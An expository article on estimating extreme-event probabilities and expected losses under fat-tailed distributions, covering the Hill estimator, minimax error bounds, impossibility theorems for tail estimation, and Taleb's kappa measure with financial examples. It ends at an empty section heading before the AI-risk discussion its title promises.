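# Estimating extreme-event probabilities from little data when tails are fat, and what this means for AI risk

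## What a fat tail is and what one may want to estimate

The statistics of extremes deals with events that are larger than most or all of those on record. Dike engineers and insurers rely on it to prepare for floods and losses larger than any yet observed. Estimation is hardest when a few events cause most of the total harm, because a short record may contain none of them. Researchers often place wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks in this group, and some now ask whether harms from artificial intelligence (AI) belong there too.

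The basic quantity is the exceedance probability, P(X > x): the probability that an event of random size X turns out larger than a stated size x. Size can mean deaths, dollars or anything else that one can measure. The tail of a distribution is the behavior of P(X > x) when x is large. In a thin tail this probability falls exponentially or faster, as it does in the exponential and normal distributions. In a fat tail it falls roughly as a power of x:

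P(X > x) = L(x) · x^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent, and the smaller it is, the fatter the tail. L(x) is a slowly varying function, which means that for any fixed k > 0 the ratio L(kx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows. Constants are slowly varying, and so is log x, which only doubles when x goes from a million to a trillion. L lets the distribution take any shape among small and medium-sized events, so the power law has to hold only for large ones. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calls the size beyond which L is practically constant the "Karamata point". In the simplest case, the Pareto distribution, L is constant above a threshold u, and P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α) for every x above u.

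Many authors write "heavy tail" instead of "fat tail", and some use it for a broader class. Definitions of the exponent also vary. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail exponent, so an α of 2.5 in that paper is a tail exponent of 1.5.

The table below gives the chance that an event already above the threshold u also exceeds 10, 100 or 1,000 times u. Under both the exponential tail in the first row and the Pareto tail with α = 2, such events exceed u by an average of u, so these two rows differ only in how the excesses are spread around that average.

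| Tail above u | Exceeds 10u | Exceeds 100u | Exceeds 1,000u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 8,100 | about 1 in 10^43 | about 1 in 10^434 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Under a Pareto tail, every tenfold increase in size divides the probability by 10^α. Under the exponential tail, an event of size 100u is practically impossible.

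The two kinds of tail also differ in how far events above a given level exceed it on average. For an exponential distribution, this average excess is the same at every level. For a Pareto tail with α above 1, it equals the level divided by (α − 1) and so grows in proportion to the level (Cirillo, 2013, *Are your data really Pareto distributed?*). With α = 1.5, losses above $1 million exceed that level by an average of $2 million, and losses above $1 billion exceed it by an average of $2 billion.

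The tail exponent also determines which averages exist. The p-th moment of X is the average of X^p, which equals the integral of p · x^(p−1) · P(X > x). Under a Pareto tail, the integrand behaves like x^(p−1−α) for large x, so the moment is finite only if p < α. The variance is therefore infinite when α is at or below 2, and the mean is infinite when α is at or below 1. Although every actual loss is finite, an infinite mean implies that the average of the observed losses never settles down, because eventually a new loss is large enough to raise it substantially. When α is above 1, the mean is αu/(α − 1), which grows rapidly as α approaches 1. It is 3u for α = 1.5, 11u for α = 1.1 and 101u for α = 1.01.

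### The lognormal, a borderline case

A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Its tail is not fat by the definition above, because it eventually falls faster than any power of x and all its moments are finite. But as with power laws, a very large total almost always comes from one very large event rather than several moderately large ones.

*Gibrat's law for cities* (Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette, 2009) explains why lognormal and power-law distributions are easy to confuse. The lognormal density can be written as a power law whose exponent rises with x, and the larger σ is, the more slowly it rises. With σ = 3.4, the exponent changes by no more than 0.3 while x grows a thousandfold, so it looks constant on a graph. Knowing the mechanism doesn't settle which distribution is right either. Cities that grow by random percentages end up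 with lognormal sizes, but a small extra term that keeps the smallest cities from shrinking away makes the distribution Pareto.

How much data it takes to tell a lognormal from a power law depends on σ and on the method. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, a lognormal with σ = 2 and an exponential distribution, their test typically could not rule out a power law for any of the three with 100 observations or fewer. *A goodness of fit test for the Pareto distribution* (2018) reports that its test rejected the Pareto hypothesis for every sample of 50 draws from a lognormal with σ = 1, but for only 12% of samples of 1,000 when σ = 3. Graphs do worse than formal tests. Cirillo generated 500 lognormal values with σ = 1 and kept the 118 largest, and two standard diagnostic plots of those values both looked Pareto. He estimates that it takes more than 10,000 observations to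 see the difference in a plot of the average excess.

With enough data, the distinction can become clear. Malevergne and colleagues applied a more powerful test to US cities and found that the largest 1,000 or so do follow a Pareto law, with α of about 1.4. But a well-known power law in the distances people travel disappeared in larger samples. According to *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026), an apparent Pareto tail covered 14 to 16% of the data in samples of a few thousand trips and was gone by 10,000. Few records of catastrophes contain anywhere near 10,000 events.

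Confusing the two curves matters because they lead to different forecasts. Suppose that losses are lognormal with σ = 2, the threshold u marks the top tenth of them, and an analyst fits a Pareto tail that exactly matches the true probabilities of exceeding u and 10u. The fitted probability of exceeding 100u is then three times the true one, and for 1,000u it is 38 times as high.

### The Hill estimator

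Power laws entered economics with Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the 19th century. Modern interest in fat tails owes much to the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, who noticed in *The variation of certain speculative prices* (1963) that the sample variance of daily changes in cotton prices kept jumping about, however many days he included. He explained this by proposing that the true variance is infinite. A theoretical curve with α = 1.7 matched daily changes from 1900 to 1905 and from 1944 to 1958, and monthly changes from 1880 to 1940. The check consisted of sliding the curve across logarithmic plots until it lay on top of the data.

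Two papers of 1975 in *The Annals of Statistics* put the subject on a firmer footing. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, gave a method for estimating the probabilities of future extremely large observations, built on what is now the generalized Pareto distribution. Hill (1975), in *A simple general approach to inference about the tail of a distribution*, supplied the formula for the tail exponent that has become standard. To use it, one sorts the observations from largest to smallest, X(1) ≥ X(2) ≥ …, and chooses a number k. The k largest observations count as the tail, and the next one down, X(k+1), serves as the threshold:

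α̂ = k / [ ln(X(1)/X(k+1)) + ln(X(2)/X(k+1)) + … + ln(X(k)/X(k+1)) ]

The formula works because, if X follows a Pareto law above a threshold, the log of the ratio of X to the threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The average of the log ratios therefore estimates 1/α, and its reciprocal estimates α.

A made-up sample contains eight losses, in millions of dollars: 24, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.4, 2.2 and 2. With k = 7, the threshold is the smallest loss, $2 million.

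| Loss | 24 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to 2 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Logarithm | 2.48 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The logarithms add up to 5.18, and the estimate is 7/5.18 = 1.35. With k = 3 the threshold rises to 3, the three log ratios add up to 3.06, and the estimate drops to 0.98. How the observations are counted also matters in so small a sample. Some papers, including *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026), count the threshold itself as one of the k observations, which raises the first estimate from 1.35 to 1.54.

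There is no generally accepted way to choose k, the number of largest observations used to estimate the tail index. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) explains that a small k makes the estimate depend heavily on a few observations, while a large k biases it by including events that are not part of the tail.

### Three quantities to estimate

We can use the eight losses to estimate three quantities: how fast the tail falls (the tail exponent), the probability of a loss above some very large size (the exceedance probability), and the average loss (the expected loss). An estimate can be tolerable for one of these and useless for another.

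The two estimates of the tail exponent, 1.35 and 0.98, do not look far apart. To turn them into an exceedance probability, one multiplies the share of losses above the threshold by the Pareto formula:

P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) · (x/X(k+1))^(−α̂)

where n is the total number of observations. For a loss above $1 billion, about forty times the largest on record, the result is 1 in 5,000 with k = 7 and 1 in 800 with k = 3. Both figures assume that the power law continues from $24 million to $1 billion. Nothing in the sample can confirm this, a difficulty that impossibility theorems make precise. Hall and Weissman (1997), in *On the estimation of extreme tail probabilities*, treat the estimation of probabilities so far outside the data as a problem in its own right.

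For such small probabilities, the relative error matters, meaning the error as a share of the true value. The two answers differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but one is six times the other. Relative errors grow the further one extrapolates beyond the threshold. Gösgens and colleagues point out that if an estimate of α is too high by a fraction θ, the extrapolated probability of exceeding x times the threshold is too low by a factor of x^(θα). If the true α is 1.5 and the estimate is 1.8, the probability of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold comes out eight times too low. A dike designed from that estimate would be too low, while an error in the other direction would make it needlessly expensive.

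The expected loss is even more sensitive to α. The average of losses above the $2 million threshold is $7.7 million with α = 1.35 and infinite with α = 0.98. The exceedance probability changes gradually. When α falls from 1.05 to 1, the chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold rises only from 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 1,000, while the mean goes from 21 times the threshold to infinity. Someone can therefore have a usable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe but not of the average loss.

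When the tail is fat, multiplying the chance of exceeding a large size K by K underestimates the expected loss from events above K. Taleb criticizes this substitution in the psychology literature. Under a thin tail the result is nearly right, because events that exceed K usually exceed it only slightly. Under a Pareto tail the true expected loss from these events is larger by a factor of α/(α − 1), which is 3 for α = 1.5 and 11 for α = 1.1. When α = 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from events larger than 1,000 times the threshold. Only about one event in 2,000 is that large, so a record of 200 losses would most likely contain none.

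### Frequency and severity

All of these quantities describe severity, meaning how large an event is once it happens. Frequency, meaning how often events happen, has to be estimated separately. If λ events a year pass the threshold, the yearly rate of events larger than x is λ · P(X > x), where P now refers to events above the threshold. With four such events a year and α = 1.5, an event more than 100 times the threshold happens once in 250 years on average.

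Records are much more informative about frequency than about severity. If events occur independently, 400 of them are enough to estimate their rate to within roughly 5%, but they may provide very little information about the chance of an event a thousand times larger than the threshold. Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. If the number of events fell from ten a year to five while α fell from 1.5 to 1.2, the incident count would look clearly better, but the yearly rate of events more than 1,000 times the threshold would rise fourfold.

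## The view that past data cannot determine tail probabilities

Very different tails can fit the same record of past events, and the probabilities they give for an event larger than any on record may differ a hundredfold. Some conclude from this that data alone cannot determine how likely such events are. Several theorems support this view, but they allow more estimation than its popular versions suggest.

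### Two tails that fit the same record

Suppose that event sizes follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and a threshold of 1, so that P(X > x) = 1/x. A second distribution is identical up to 100 but has a tail exponent of 2 above that, where P(X > x) = 100/x². The table compares this kinked tail with the plain one.

| | Plain tail | Kinked tail |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
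| Chance of exceeding 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of exceeding 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Mean | infinite | 6.6 |

An analyst has 50 independent observations from one of two distributions that are identical up to 100 and differ only above it. Under either distribution, each observation has a 99% chance of being at most 100, so the chance that all 50 are is 0.99^50, or about 60%. In that case, the sample contains no information about which tail is the true one.

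No statistical method can avoid this problem. Given the same 50 numbers, a method produces the same estimate whichever tail is true, and no estimate of the exponent can be closer than 0.5 to both 1 and 2. So for at least one of the two tails, the method misses by 0.5 or more in at least half of these uninformative samples, which is 30% of all samples. Similarly, any estimate of the chance of exceeding 10,000 is wrong by a factor of at least 10 for one of the tails. Any estimate of the mean is infinitely far off for one of them, since one mean is 6.6 and the other is infinite. Yet the same 50 observations support a rough estimate of the chance of exceeding 10, which is 1 in 10 under both tails.

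In the other 40% of samples, at least one observation exceeds 100. Usually only one does, and its size is rarely enough to tell which tail is the true one. An observation of 150 favors the kinked tail by odds of only 4 to 3. An observation of 1,000 favors the plain tail by 5 to 1, but even under the plain tail only a tenth of the observations above 100 are that large.

More data would resolve this case. In a sample of 5,000, about 50 observations exceed 100, enough to tell an exponent of 1 from an exponent of 2. But the same difficulty arises for a tail with its kink at 10,000, because all 5,000 observations fall below that point about 60% of the time, just as all 50 observations in the smaller sample fell below 100.

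### How accurately anyone can estimate the tail exponent

One can object that the kinked tail is contrived. An analyst might instead assume that the real tail settles toward a power law in an orderly way, which rules out large jumps in the exponent far from the center. In *Best Attainable Rates of Convergence for Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation*, Hall and Welsh (1984) derived the best accuracy any estimator can achieve under this kind of assumption and gave simple estimators that achieve it. Novak (2014) later reached the same limit in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails*, using a pair of distributions much like the two above.

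The assumption is that, for large x,

P(X > x) = c · x^(−α) · (1 + deviation),

where the deviation is at most some constant times x^(−bα). The number b measures how quickly the tail approaches an exact power law. Since x^(−α) is proportional to the exceedance probability itself, we can read b off directly. At a size that one event in 10,000 exceeds, the deviation from a power law may be around 0.01% if b = 1, but around 10% if b = 0.25, leaving constants aside. For Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution whose tail exponent equals its "degrees of freedom", b is 2 divided by the exponent. It equals 1 when the exponent is 2 and 0.25 when the exponent is 8.

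Novak takes a Pareto distribution with exponent α and compares it with a copy in which the exponent rises to α + γ beyond some size T. To satisfy the assumption, the jump γ has to get smaller as T moves outward, and Novak sets γ = T^(−αb). A far-out kink is therefore small, while a kink close to the center is larger but has many observations beyond it that could reveal it. The hardest case to detect lies in between, and a short calculation locates it:

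1. If the Pareto threshold is 1, about n · T^(−α) of the n observations fall beyond T.
2. From k observations in the tail, one can estimate an exponent to within a relative error of about 1/√k. The observations beyond T therefore fail to reveal the kink if γ is no larger than about 1/√(n · T^(−α)), ignoring a factor that depends on α.
3. Substituting γ = T^(−αb) and solving gives T^α = n^(1/(2b+1)) and γ = n^(−b/(2b+1)).

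If an estimator cannot detect a jump of size γ, its error cannot reliably be smaller than about γ/2. The best attainable error in α therefore shrinks like n^(−b/(2b+1)), the Hall–Welsh rate. The table shows this error for two values of b, and how many of the largest observations the Hill estimator can use before the departure from a power law spoils the result. That number is about n^(2b/(2b+1)). All figures omit constants that depend on the distribution.

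| Observations | Error in α, b = 1 | Error in α, b = 0.25 | Usable observations, b = 1 | Usable observations, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 22 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 464 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10,000 | 100 |

Halving the error of an ordinary average with finite variance takes four times as much data. Halving the error in α takes eight times as much if b = 1 and 64 times as much if b = 0.25. If the true α is 1, an error of 0.22 changes the estimated chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold by a factor of more than four, and an error of 0.46 changes it by a factor of about 25.

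To turn the construction into a precise bound, Novak uses the Hellinger distance d, which measures how little two probability densities f₀ and f₁ overlap:

d² = 1 − ∫ √(f₀ · f₁)

Under at least one of the two candidates, any estimator has a probability of at least (1 − d²)^(2n)/4 of missing the true value by half the gap between them or more. The bound also applies when a sample contains some information about the tail, but too little. For the plain and kinked tails of the earlier example, d² is about 0.00057. With 1,000 observations, about ten of which exceed 100, any estimator still has at least an 8% chance of missing the exponent by 0.5 or more under one of the two tails. With 5,000 observations, the bound falls below 0.1%.

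With α = 1, b = 0.25 and 10,000 observations, the kink in Novak's own pair of distributions lies at about 464, and the exponent beyond it is 1.22 instead of 1. Only about 22 observations fall beyond the kink, so any estimator has at least a 19% chance of missing the exponent by at least 0.11 under one of the two distributions. The probability of an event 1,000 times larger than the kink differs between them by a factor of 4.4. Exceedance probabilities also depend on the constant c, which Novak shows is harder to estimate than α. The lower limit on the error for c is larger by a factor that grows like the logarithm of n.

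All of these calculations treat b as known, which it rarely is. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient*, showed that when b is unknown, even the best possible estimator has an error larger by a factor proportional to (log log n)^(b/(2b+1)). The logarithm of a logarithm grows so slowly that this factor is small in practice. They state their lower bound for samples of about nine million or more, and at nine million the factor is only about 1.4 for b = 1.

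A second result in the same paper matters more for small samples. If one assumes only that the deviation from a power law stays below some constant times x^(−bα), no estimator of b converges to the true value for every distribution that meets the assumption. An analyst with 100 observations therefore cannot rely on the data to show whether the error in α is closer to 0.22 or to 0.46. An analyst can estimate b under the stricter assumption that the deviation follows a power of x, and *Adaptive Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation*, by Hall and Welsh, gives methods that adjust to the data in this way. But the stricter assumption is also about the far tail, where there are few observations to check it against.

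### No estimator works for every distribution

The Hall–Welsh rate applies to estimates of the tail exponent and assumes a power law. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) drop that assumption and directly study the probability that, after n independent observations from an unknown distribution, the next one will exceed the largest so far. For any continuous distribution, this probability averages 1/(n + 1) over all possible samples. For a particular sample, however, it may be several times higher or lower, and the problem is to tell which from the data.

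They say an estimator "learns" the probability in relative error if a large enough sample brings the ratio of the estimate to the true value as close to 1 as one likes, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. They prove that no estimator does this for every distribution by constructing, for any given estimator, a distribution on which it fails.

The construction starts from the geometric distribution, in which the values 1, 2, 3, … have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Mossel and Ohannessian keep the first probability and split each later one between two neighboring values, giving one value a quarter of it and the other three quarters. Values 2 and 3 then share a probability of 1/4, values 4 and 5 share 1/8, and values 6 and 7 share 1/16. They leave open which value in each pair gets the larger share, then choose it one pair at a time in the proof.

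Suppose two distributions, A and B, are built with the same choices for every pair up to 4 and 5, but with opposite choices for the pair 6 and 7.

| Value | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 56/64 | 56/64 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 3/64 |
| 7 | 3/64 | 1/64 |
| 8 or more | 4/64 | 4/64 |
| 7 or more | 7/64 | 5/64 |

The next step is a coupling, which draws from A and B together so that the two draws match as often as possible while each, taken alone, still follows its own distribution. If A gives 5 or less, B gives the same number. If A gives 6 or 7, both draws are 6 a quarter of the time, both are 7 a quarter of the time, and A gives 7 while B gives 6 half of the time. If A gives 8 or more, B also gives 8 or more, chosen independently.

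If the sample from A in 52 such pairs of draws contains every value from 1 to 6 and nothing larger, the sample from B must be identical, because 7 never came up under A. Any estimator therefore gives the same estimate for both. But the true probability of exceeding 6 is 7/64 under A and 5/64 under B, so any estimate must be off by at least a sixth of the true value for one of them.

Samples like this are uncommon, but they don't become rarer in later steps of the proof. At each new pair the probabilities halve and the number of draws doubles, and Mossel and Ohannessian show that the chance of such a sample stays above 2 in 10,000. An estimator that was almost always accurate under both A and B would have to be accurate under both for some of these samples, which is impossible. With 52 draws, every estimator must therefore fail under at least one of A and B, however the probabilities of 8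 or more are later divided.

The proof keeps whichever choice makes the estimator fail, then moves on to values 8 and 9 with 104 draws, to 10 and 11 with 208 draws, and so on forever. The result is one fixed distribution under which the estimator fails at infinitely many sample sizes. In the samples used in the proof, the values that never appeared are exactly those above the maximum, so the argument applies both to new values in general and to record-breaking ones. In the journal version of the paper, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) extend the argument to continuous distributions.

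The theorem rules out a universal method, but the failure it guarantees is small. With the constants in the proof, the relative error exceeds 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, and the two mathematicians did not try hard to improve those constants. The theorem therefore does not show that estimates of tail probabilities are usually far off.

Excluding oddly shaped distributions would not help much. Beirlant and Devroye (1999), in *On the impossibility of estimating densities in the extreme tail*, studied the harder task of estimating the whole probability density of the largest observation in a sample. They proved that no method succeeds for every distribution, even among those whose densities have a single peak and derivatives of every order. Smoothness alone constrains the tail too little. The assumptions that make extrapolation possible restrict the shape of the tail itself, as those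 of extreme value theory do.

### Thin tails as the hard case

All the distributions in Mossel and Ohannessian's proof have thin tails, since the chance of exceeding x halves each time x increases by two. This is in tension with the popular claim that rare events are impossible to estimate because tails are fat. When outcomes are whole numbers, as in the theorem, power-law families are learnable by a simple method that has been available since the 1950s.

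The Good–Turing estimator estimates the total probability of all values that have not yet appeared, which is the "missing mass" in the paper's title. The estimate is the share of observations whose value occurs exactly once in the sample. If 12 of 100 recorded words occur only once, the estimated chance that the next word is new is 12%. Linguists have long used such methods to assign probabilities to word sequences that are absent from their texts.

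The Good–Turing estimator works when the number of values that occur once keeps growing with the sample, because random fluctuations then become small relative to that number. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1, about 7 values occur exactly once in 100 draws, about 70 in 10,000 draws and about 700 in a million. Under the geometric distribution with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an average of about 1.4 values occur once whether the sample contains a hundred draws or a million, so the relative error never shrinks. According to Mossel and Ohannessian, the estimator also works for some tails that are thinner than any power law but fatter than the geometric.

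Mossel and Ohannessian write that for estimating probabilities of rare events, "heavy tails are both necessary and sufficient." But they also show that heavy tails are not necessary if one assumes that the distribution is exactly geometric. A single unknown number then describes the whole distribution. One can estimate that number from the sample average and use it to calculate the missing mass, and they prove that the relative error of this calculation goes to zero. Thin tails are therefore a problem only for someone who does not know their exact form. But as Novak remarks about such narrow families in general, one usually cannot check reliably whether the true distribution belongs to the chosen family.

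"Sufficient" also needs qualifying when the concern is catastrophes. Under a power law, most of the missing mass lies in the gaps between observed values, and very little lies beyond the maximum. After 10,000 draws with a tail exponent of 1, the chance that the next value is new is about 0.7%, while the chance that it breaks the record is about 0.01%. Accurately estimating how likely a new value is does not guarantee an accurate estimate of how likely a new record is, and it is even less informative about the chance of an event a hundred times larger than the record.

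An error in the chance of breaking a record affects the expected loss much more when the tail is fat than when it is thin, which is why Taleb's arguments concentrate on averages. In the example with 52 draws, A and B imply different chances of a 7 or more, but both make a value far above 7 extremely unlikely. When the tail is thin, an error of a sixth in the chance of breaking the record therefore makes little difference to the expected loss.

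### Learnable in the limit and learned from a small sample

A guarantee that an estimator eventually succeeds does not specify how much data it needs. In Mossel and Ohannessian's definition, the required sample size may depend on the unknown distribution, so an analyst cannot work it out in advance. For example, the plain and kinked tails both follow a power law beyond 100, and the Hill estimator converges to the right exponent for each if one raises the threshold gradually as the sample grows. But with 50 observations, the two tails are still indistinguishable most of the time.

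Mossel and Ohannessian give an even simpler pair. Suppose 100 trials have all had the same uneventful outcome. The chance of any other outcome could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The probability of 100 uneventful trials in a row is 99% in the first case and 99.99% in the second. One would expect this record in either case, although the chance of a surprise differs by a factor of 100. Enough further trials could distinguish these two cases, but however many trials one runs, some pair of smaller probabilities will present the same problem.

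The same gap exists among fat tails. Carpentier and Kim describe an estimator of α that converges to the true value for every distribution whose tail approaches c · x^(−α), however slowly. The estimator compares the number of observations above a threshold with the number above 2.72 times that threshold. One safe choice of threshold is the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is about 9 for 10,000 observations and about 14 for a million. If the true tail has a kink at 100, this threshold doesn't reach it until the sample contains about 10^43 observations, and until then the estimate describes the wrong part of the distribution. A threshold that rises faster would pass the kink sooner but leave fewer observations to work with.

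No rule for choosing k, the number of largest observations used, removes the problem. Carpentier and Kim point out that no rate of convergence holds for all of these distributions. Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, make a similar point about the bias that the Hill estimator picks up from observations outside the true tail. For any rule and any true exponent, there is some distribution for which this bias disappears as slowly as one likes.

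### What 10,000 simulated observations show

These are worst-case results. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron tested the Hill estimator on a more ordinary family, the Lévy-stable distributions, which researchers have used for decades to describe price changes. These distributions arise as limits of sums of many independent random terms, and they include Mandelbrot's curve for cotton prices. A Lévy-stable distribution is normal when its exponent α is exactly 2 and has a power-law tail with exponent α when α is below 2.

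Weron generated 10,000 values for each of four exponents. He then plotted the Hill estimate against k and looked for a range where the curve was roughly flat, which is a common way to choose k.

| True exponent | Hill estimate from 10,000 draws |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| 1.8 | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| 1.95 | 4.4 to 4.6 |

The estimates are close for exponents of 1.0 and 1.5 but badly wrong for those near 2. A stable distribution with α close to 2 looks much like a normal distribution near its center. Between the center and the far tail, its exceedance probability falls like a power law with an exponent larger than the true one. When the true exponent is 1.8, the Hill curve is flat for k between 200 and 400, which makes the wrong estimate look trustworthy. Only k below 50 gives an estimate near 1.8. When the true exponent is 1.95, no value of k gives the right estimate.

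Very large samples, which few researchers ever have, help only partly. With a million draws and a true exponent of 1.8, Weron got good estimates only when he used the 400 largest values or fewer, which is 0.04% of the sample. For an exponent of 1.95, he still got no good estimate, however many of the largest values he used. With 100 million draws, the estimate for 1.95 dropped below 2, but only when he used fewer than 20,000 of the largest values.

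Stable distributions with exponents of 1.8 and 1.95 have b = 1, the more favorable of the two cases in the table of Hall–Welsh rates. But the table omits constants, which cause the difficulty here. For a stable distribution of standard scale, the tail approaches c · x^(−α), where c is about 0.32 when α = 1 but only about 0.02 when α = 1.95. The true power law therefore describes only a tiny fraction of the observations.

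If the true exponent is 1.8, an estimate of 2.85 is too high by about 1. Using that estimate to extrapolate from the 300 largest of 10,000 values makes the estimated probability of exceeding 100 times the threshold roughly fifty times too low. Both exponents imply a finite mean, but 2.85 also implies a finite variance, while the true variance is infinite.

Economists and physicists had rejected stable distributions for price changes because their estimates of the exponent were near 3. Weron's simulations show that a true exponent of 1.8 can produce such estimates. He adds that a true exponent above 2 is also possible, so the estimates do not establish whether the variance of price changes is finite.

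## The view that expected losses are out of reach even when probabilities are not

Decisions about risk depend on how much harm an event would do as well as how likely it is. Nassim Taleb, a professor of risk engineering at New York University and former derivatives trader, has built a research program on this point. He argues that when losses are fat-tailed, people can often judge whether a loss will exceed a moderate size but can rarely estimate the average loss, because the average depends on extreme losses missing from the record. He concludes that people should spend less effort forecasting such losses and more limiting how much they can lose.

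### Why averages settle down so slowly

The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of independent observations converges to the true mean whenever that mean is finite, but it doesn't specify how many observations this takes. Under a Pareto tail, the largest fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1−1/α) of the mean. With α = 1.16, this gives the "80/20" rule, in which the largest fifth of events account for four fifths of the total. With α = 1.125, the largest one in 1,000 events account for 46% of the mean, and the largest one in a million still account for 22%. A record of 1,000 events contains about one event from the first group and almost certainly none from the second, so its average is usually too low until a very large event raises it sharply.

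When α lies between 1 and 2, the error of the average of n observations shrinks like n^(−(1−1/α)). Halving the error takes eight times as much data if α = 1.5 and 512 times as much if α = 1.125. Taleb calculates how many observations it takes for their average to be as reliable as the average of 30 normally distributed ones. The second column of the table shows his figures for one-tailed Lévy-stable distributions.

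| α | Observations needed, same scale parameter | Observations needed, same average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 30 | 30 |
| 1.75 | 79 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 737 | 164 |
| 1.25 | 1.9 million | 4,900 |
| 1.125 | 186 trillion | 4.4 million |

The figure of 186 trillion, or about 10^14, comes from comparing distributions with the same scale parameter. In that comparison, a single observation with α = 1.125 already lies, on average, seven times as far from its mean as a normal one. Most of the 186 trillion observations are needed to offset this larger initial spread. The third column removes the difference in spread and shows only the effect of slow convergence. The resulting 4.4 million observations are still far more than any record of catastrophes contains. This number depends heavily on α, falling to about 230,000 for α = 1.16.

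### The κ measure

The tail exponent describes what happens far out in the tail, while analysts have to work with samples of 50 or 500. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, therefore proposed a measure called κ (kappa), which applies to any distribution with a finite mean and to any sample size. Let M(n) be the average absolute difference between the sum of n observations and its expected value. Then κ is the number that satisfies

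M(n) / M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ))

For a normal distribution, M(n) grows like the square root of n, so κ is 0. If κ were 1, M(n) would grow in proportion to n, and averaging more observations would not reduce the error.

To make κ easier to interpret, the last column of the table shows how many normally distributed observations with the same average deviation would give an equally reliable average.

| Distribution | κ for 100 observations | Equivalent normal observations |
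|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 100 |
| Exponential | 0.07 | 85 |
| Student's t, α = 3 | 0.16 | 67 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.28 | 47 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.45 | 26 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.63 | 12 |
| Pareto, α = 1.25 | 0.77 | 6 |

Two distributions with the same tail exponent can have quite different values of κ, as the two rows with α = 3 show. Taleb regards the usual confidence intervals as unreliable once κ exceeds 0.15. He estimates κ at about 0.2 for the S&P 500 index of American stocks and between 0.3 and 0.7 for single stocks. For a lognormal distribution, κ rises from near 0 to near 1 as σ increases. So someone who only wants to know how far to trust an average gains little from knowing whether the data are Pareto or lognormal with a large σ.

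Some sample sizes in the same paper are too high. Taleb writes that a Student's t distribution with α = 3 needs 120 observations to match 30 from a normal distribution. That number comes from a shortcut formula, and calculating it from the definition of κ gives 44.

### One day in 46 years of silver prices

In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) tested how much single events matter in practice, using daily changes in 43 stock indices, currencies, interest rates and commodities over periods of 16 to 56 years. For each series, he calculated the share of the fourth moment (the average fourth power of the changes) that came from the day with the largest change. In 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the largest draw's share should be about 0.6%.

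In 46 years of data on silver, a single day accounted for 94% of the fourth moment, and in 56 years of data on the S&P 500, a single day accounted for 79%. These are among the most extreme cases, but in the median series the largest day still accounted for 12%. Even the lowest share, 2% for wheat and for 30-year bonds, was three times what a normal distribution would produce.

The fourth moment determines how accurately one can measure the variance, which many standard tools of finance rely on. If the fourth moment depends on a single day, nobody can tell how far the measured variance is from the true one. Taleb concludes that regression, portfolio theory and other methods based on squared deviations fail on such data.

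This is weaker evidence about expected losses, because raising changes to the fourth power magnifies the largest ones. Taleb's figures imply that the same two days accounted for only about 11% of the measured variance for silver and 5% for the S&P 500. Their share of an ordinary average would be smaller still. If market prices have tail exponents near 3, as many estimates suggest, their averages converge reasonably fast. The case against estimating expected losses is much stronger where α is close to 1.

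Across all 43 series in the study, falls of more than 5 average deviations had a mean size of 6.7, those of more than 10 averaged 14.7, and those of more than 20 averaged 38.8, although there were only 11 in the last group. The average excess over a threshold grows as the threshold rises, as it does under a Pareto tail. There is therefore no typical crisis to use in a stress test that checks whether a bank can survive "a crisis". Years with many large moves also did not predict more large moves in the following year, whereas the size of ordinary fluctuations was predictable.

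One could instead try to calculate the expected loss from the tail exponent, α. Taleb reports more than 40,000 estimates of α for economic variables, with an average error above 1. A change in α smaller than that error can multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten. But the estimates come from different variables, whose true exponents may differ, so their spread overstates the error of any one estimate. Taleb's 2020 book also accepts that α can often be estimated.

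### The fourth quadrant

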